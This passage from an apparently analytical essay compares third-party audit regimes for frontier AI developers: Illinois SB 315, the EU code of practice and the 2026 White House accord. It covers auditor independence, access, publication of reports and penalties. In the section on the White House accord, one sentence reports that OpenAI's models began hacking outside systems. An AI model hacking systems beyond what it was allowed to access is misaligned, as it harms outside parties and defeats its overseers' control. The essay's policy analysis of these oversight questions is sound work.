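| Status | Binding, with audits from January 2028 | A voluntary way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act | Voluntary |
| What the outsider examines | Whether the developer obeys the law and follows its own safety framework | Severe risks from a model | Whether the developer's controls work |
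| Who chooses the outsider | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | No rule | No rule |
| Who counts as qualified and independent | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | An external evaluator with relevant expertise | No definition |
| What the outsider may see | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Enough access and information to run the tests | No rule |
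| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report | A summary of the developer's own report, in some cases | Nothing |
| What follows from a bad report | The state can sue for penalties if the developer broke the law | The European Commission can fine a developer that broke the AI Act | A board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |

### How Illinois came to require audits

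Legislators in other states had already tried to require audits. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so auditors would have had to consider whether a model was too dangerous. A state agency would have written binding rules for the audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. In New York, an early version of the RAISE Act required yearly audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

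California and New York both have laws on frontier AI, but neither law includes anything like Illinois's audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from requiring developers to disclose information to requiring outside checks.

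Illinois legislators passed SB 315, an AI safety bill, quickly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a record of the bill's progress, shows that the first of four Senate amendments arrived on May 11, 2026, and the last on May 21, when the Senate passed the bill 52–5. The House passed it 110–0 six days later, and nobody voted against it in committee. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said she wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

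### What the Illinois audit covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because of the revenue test, a company like Safe Superintelligence could train an extremely capable model without needing an audit if it hadn't yet sold anything. Anthropic's proposed federal law would cover such a company if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

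Each covered developer must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it stops people from stealing a model, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use.

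The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these requirements. But the Act doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be or set a minimum standard for safeguards, so a developer with an undemanding framework could get a good report, as in other compliance reviews. SB 1047 would have partly avoided this weakness by prohibiting unreasonable risks.

Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and must not retaliate against employees who report dangers, but the auditor doesn't have to check compliance with either duty. However, the framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor would see part of its incident handling.

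Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties both begin on January 1, 2028. The first auditors may therefore have only a short period of legally required compliance to examine. The Act also requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for completing the audit.

### Who may audit in Illinois

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm that had subcontracted a few specialists could probably meet this test. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, and no equivalent standards exist yet for frontier AI. A small technical non-profit might find it harder than an accounting firm to prove that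 it meets this requirement.

No state body approves auditors in advance. The developer judges whether its auditor is competent, and the attorney general could challenge that judgement in court by arguing that the developer had failed to get the audit the law requires.

The Act has two main rules on independence. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make the fee, or its size, depend on the audit's results. An audit firm therefore couldn't own shares in the developer or earn a bonus for a favourable report.

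Other conflicts are harder to classify because the Act doesn't define "financial interest". If a firm earns $2 million a year from auditing a developer and $20 million from advising it, a court might decide that the advisory fees give the firm a financial interest in the developer, or that the phrase covers only investments and loans. After Enron, Congress removed much of this uncertainty for financial auditors by listing services they may not sell to companies they audit. The Illinois Act has no such list. It also doesn't expressly bar auditors from reviewing controls they helped design, require a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and developers, or limit how long a firm may audit the same developer.

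The Act expressly allows the developer to pay the auditor, so the ordinary audit fee is legal. The auditor in the earlier calculation, which concealed a problem in the hope of being hired again, would comply with both rules. A developer could also replace a critical auditor after one year, as X did in Europe, without having to explain why.

The Act requires the auditor's report to list the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages those conflicts. A reader could learn, for example, that a member of the team used to work for the developer. The lead auditor must also sign the report, which puts that person's reputation at risk.

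### What Illinois auditors can see and publish

The developer must give its auditor all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published under the Act. METR has no such legal right at Anthropic. The Act mentions materials but not people, so an auditor might have to argue that it needs to interview staff. Chiodo considers these interviews the most important part of the job.

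To protect secrets, the developer may make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and the copying or keeping of files. These precautions are sensible for information that could help someone build a weapon or steal a model, but they could also make it hard to check the auditor's work later. The Act doesn't provide for such checks or exempt auditors' working papers from the restrictions.

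The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material failures and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. The auditor must explain its methods and what kind of information it reviewed. This could help readers avoid some of the confusion that HireVue's audit caused, because the report would make clear if the auditor had looked at only one part of the company.

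Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Like New York City, Illinois has no public register of audits, but both offices will still hold copies if a company takes a report off its website.

The developer decides what to redact. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The Act doesn't give the auditor a right to object publicly, and a developer could use the confidentiality terms to prevent the auditor from doing so. Anthropic, however, lets METR comment on whether redactions are justified.

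State officials may not see the full report either. If they ask for it, the developer must give them access "with redactions". The Act also exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit. But the Act gives officials no clear right to the full report. An official who could read it would be better placed than anyone else outside the company to judge both the developer and the auditor, without making dangerous details public.

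### Penalties in Illinois

An unfavorable audit report carries no penalty by itself, and the developer doesn't have to accept the auditor's recommendations. But a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, and the attorney general will receive a report describing the failure. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In Bovens's terms, the report goes to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, and most outside assessments of frontier developers have had no such recipient.

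The penalties are small for these companies. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year earns $3 million in less than three hours. A thorough audit might cost more than the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation, so a developer that cared only about money could prefer to pay the penalty. Bad publicity would probably deter most companies from refusing an audit outright, but it would do less to deter them from hiring a cheap, undemanding auditor and complying only on paper.

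Members of the public can't sue under the Act, but they keep any right they have to sue under other laws. The Act's penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor that hid a serious problem would face no penalty under it. Employees who work on serious risks can tell the state if they reasonably believe that their company has broken the Act or created a catastrophic danger, and the company may not punish them for doing so. These provisions may make exposure more likely, and so make an auditor less willing to hide problems that many employees know about.

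A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company that advertised a critical audit as a clean one could therefore face a penalty. This is a useful check on "safety-washing", because anyone could compare the advertisement with the auditor's published report.

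Illinois also requires each covered developer to pay the state a share of the cost of administering the Act. This levy resembles a common fund, but it does not pay auditors. Legislators could extend it to cover auditors' fees and let the state assign the auditors, which would address the main remaining weakness.

### Proposals to approve or register auditors

Several other bills focus on the auditors. California's AB 1405, from 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a state register and giving the public a way to report misconduct. The register would make it easier to find out who audits AI companies and whether people have complained about those auditors, but it wouldn't prevent a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor on the list.

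SB 813, which California legislators began considering the same year, would go further and set standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the original version, the attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have had some protection from lawsuits over harm. Virginia's HB 797 also uses the IVO concept. An IVO that could lose its recognition would have more reason to be careful than an ordinary auditor in Illinois. But legal protection for certified developers makes a bad certificate more harmful, because it could make it harder for injured people to win compensation as well as misleading them about the risk.

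A draft federal bill from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. By September, Congress was at an impasse and President Trump opposed federal legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

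A federal law could replace the Illinois audits in two ways. The Illinois Act lets developers comply by following federal rules that the state considers equivalent, but only if those rules require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the Act's. Congress could also override state laws on AI, as some of its members have tried to do. If it did so before 2028 without requiring audits, the first Illinois audits might never take place.

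### Outside evaluators under the EU's code

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice published in 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to test a model for severe risks themselves and also to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it.

The code exempts a developer from using outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable model that has already been assessed. It also exempts a developer that started looking early enough and still couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exemption is understandable because so few assessors are available. But assessors might also turn down the work because the developer offered too little time or demanded control over what they published, and the developer could then report that it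 had found nobody.

These outsiders are evaluators rather than auditors, so in the earlier example of twelve models they might find a dangerous capability in one model but miss the two faulty test records. An Illinois auditor would be more likely to find the faulty records but miss the dangerous capability.

A developer must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model the office supervises. The report must include any available reports from outside evaluators and explain why the developer chose those evaluators or why it used none. The office can therefore question the choice of evaluator, whereas no Illinois official has a specific duty to do so. The public gets less information than in Illinois, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce severe risks.

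The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, or 100 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. To fine a developer over a poor evaluation, the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken the law.

### The White House accord

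On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that they agreed to set up:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks.
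- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure the company acts on them.

The plan resembles the three lines of internal audit theory, with an outside auditor added. The auditor can reach the directors without going through the chief executive, which could have mattered at OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who had heard those warnings could have taken them to the board.

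But none of the four layers includes the public. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the company doesn't have to publish them or send them to the government. The accord could make management answerable to directors without making the company answerable to anyone else. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company hire someone who mostly tests models and never examines how the company makes decisions.

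The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. According to Stan, each company agreed to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. (The December list names SpaceX in place of xAI.)

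The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before they have to set the standards that the auditors will presumably use. An auditor that arrives early could point out weak or vague standards while the company can still change them. But it might then be less willing to criticise standards it had helped to write. The companies also haven't agreed on a date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no findings a year later.

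### Who could count as an auditor

Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, calls the lack of a definition a critical gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't establish who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to deal with conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, one might hire a firm that had helped to design its controls and agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Customers might still take a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

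She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and independent reviews of assessors' work. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules could bring it business and keep out cheaper competitors. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that audits technology companies, also wants rules for auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), he argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from rivals who undercut them.

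The commercial firms' objection has merit even though they have an interest in the outcome. Under the reported terms, a developer could hire almost any outside firm and call it independent, and the New York and European audits show that companies and auditors use such freedom. But the firms' solution deserves some caution, because accreditation in cybersecurity or company controls is good evidence that a firm knows how to conduct an audit but weak evidence that it can judge a test for biological weapons. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

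As a sign of progress, she cites a joint service from the American accountants' professional body and the AI Underwriting Company. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests would suit fast-changing systems better than the yearly audits in Illinois. But testing whether an agent is safe for a business to use is quite different from auditing whether a developer could lose control of its most powerful model.

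### The case for voluntary commitments

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. He told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who misuse the models. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety.

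The complexity of the models is a good reason not to rely on government inspectors who lack technical skills, but a regulator could assign qualified experts without letting developers choose who checks them. Law enforcement agencies can pursue a criminal who uses a model, but the accord gives them no role when an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate.

A better argument for voluntary commitments is that they can take effect sooner. If the companies keep their promise, they will have external auditors a year before Illinois requires any. Nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier developer looks like, and a law that fixed the details now might require the wrong ones. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that those standards will become law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described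 the accord as a start.

This argument holds only if others can learn from the early audits, as accountants learned from public frauds. If the first reports under the accord stay with the companies' boards, legislators won't know which methods worked. A company with an embarrassing report will also have a strong reason to keep it private. The companies could fix this without a new law by publishing their auditors' names, contract terms and redacted reports.

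The lack of enforcement is harder to fix voluntarily. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a news report that describes the accord as nonbinding, and the administration announced no penalty for breaking it. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The government can pressure companies informally, but the public can't tell when it will do so or whether it would pressure a company it favours. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers will reduce the risks.

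### The first appointments

Anthropic began choosing outside assessors before the accord. It picked the consulting firm Accenture for safety evaluations around September 19 (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*), and METR's researchers began work at Anthropic's offices in October. Either appointment might satisfy the promise to hire an "auditor or evaluator", although METR takes no payment and neither appointment began as a response to the accord.

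Accenture should depend less on Anthropic's goodwill than METR does, because it has many more clients and could survive the loss of one AI developer. But in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so Accenture has a commercial reason to want customers to trust those models. The partnership doesn't break Anthropic's rule against evaluators owning its shares. If Anthropic chose Accenture for its audit in 2028, Illinois might have to decide whether the partnership is a financial interest, while under the accord Anthropic can decide that itself.
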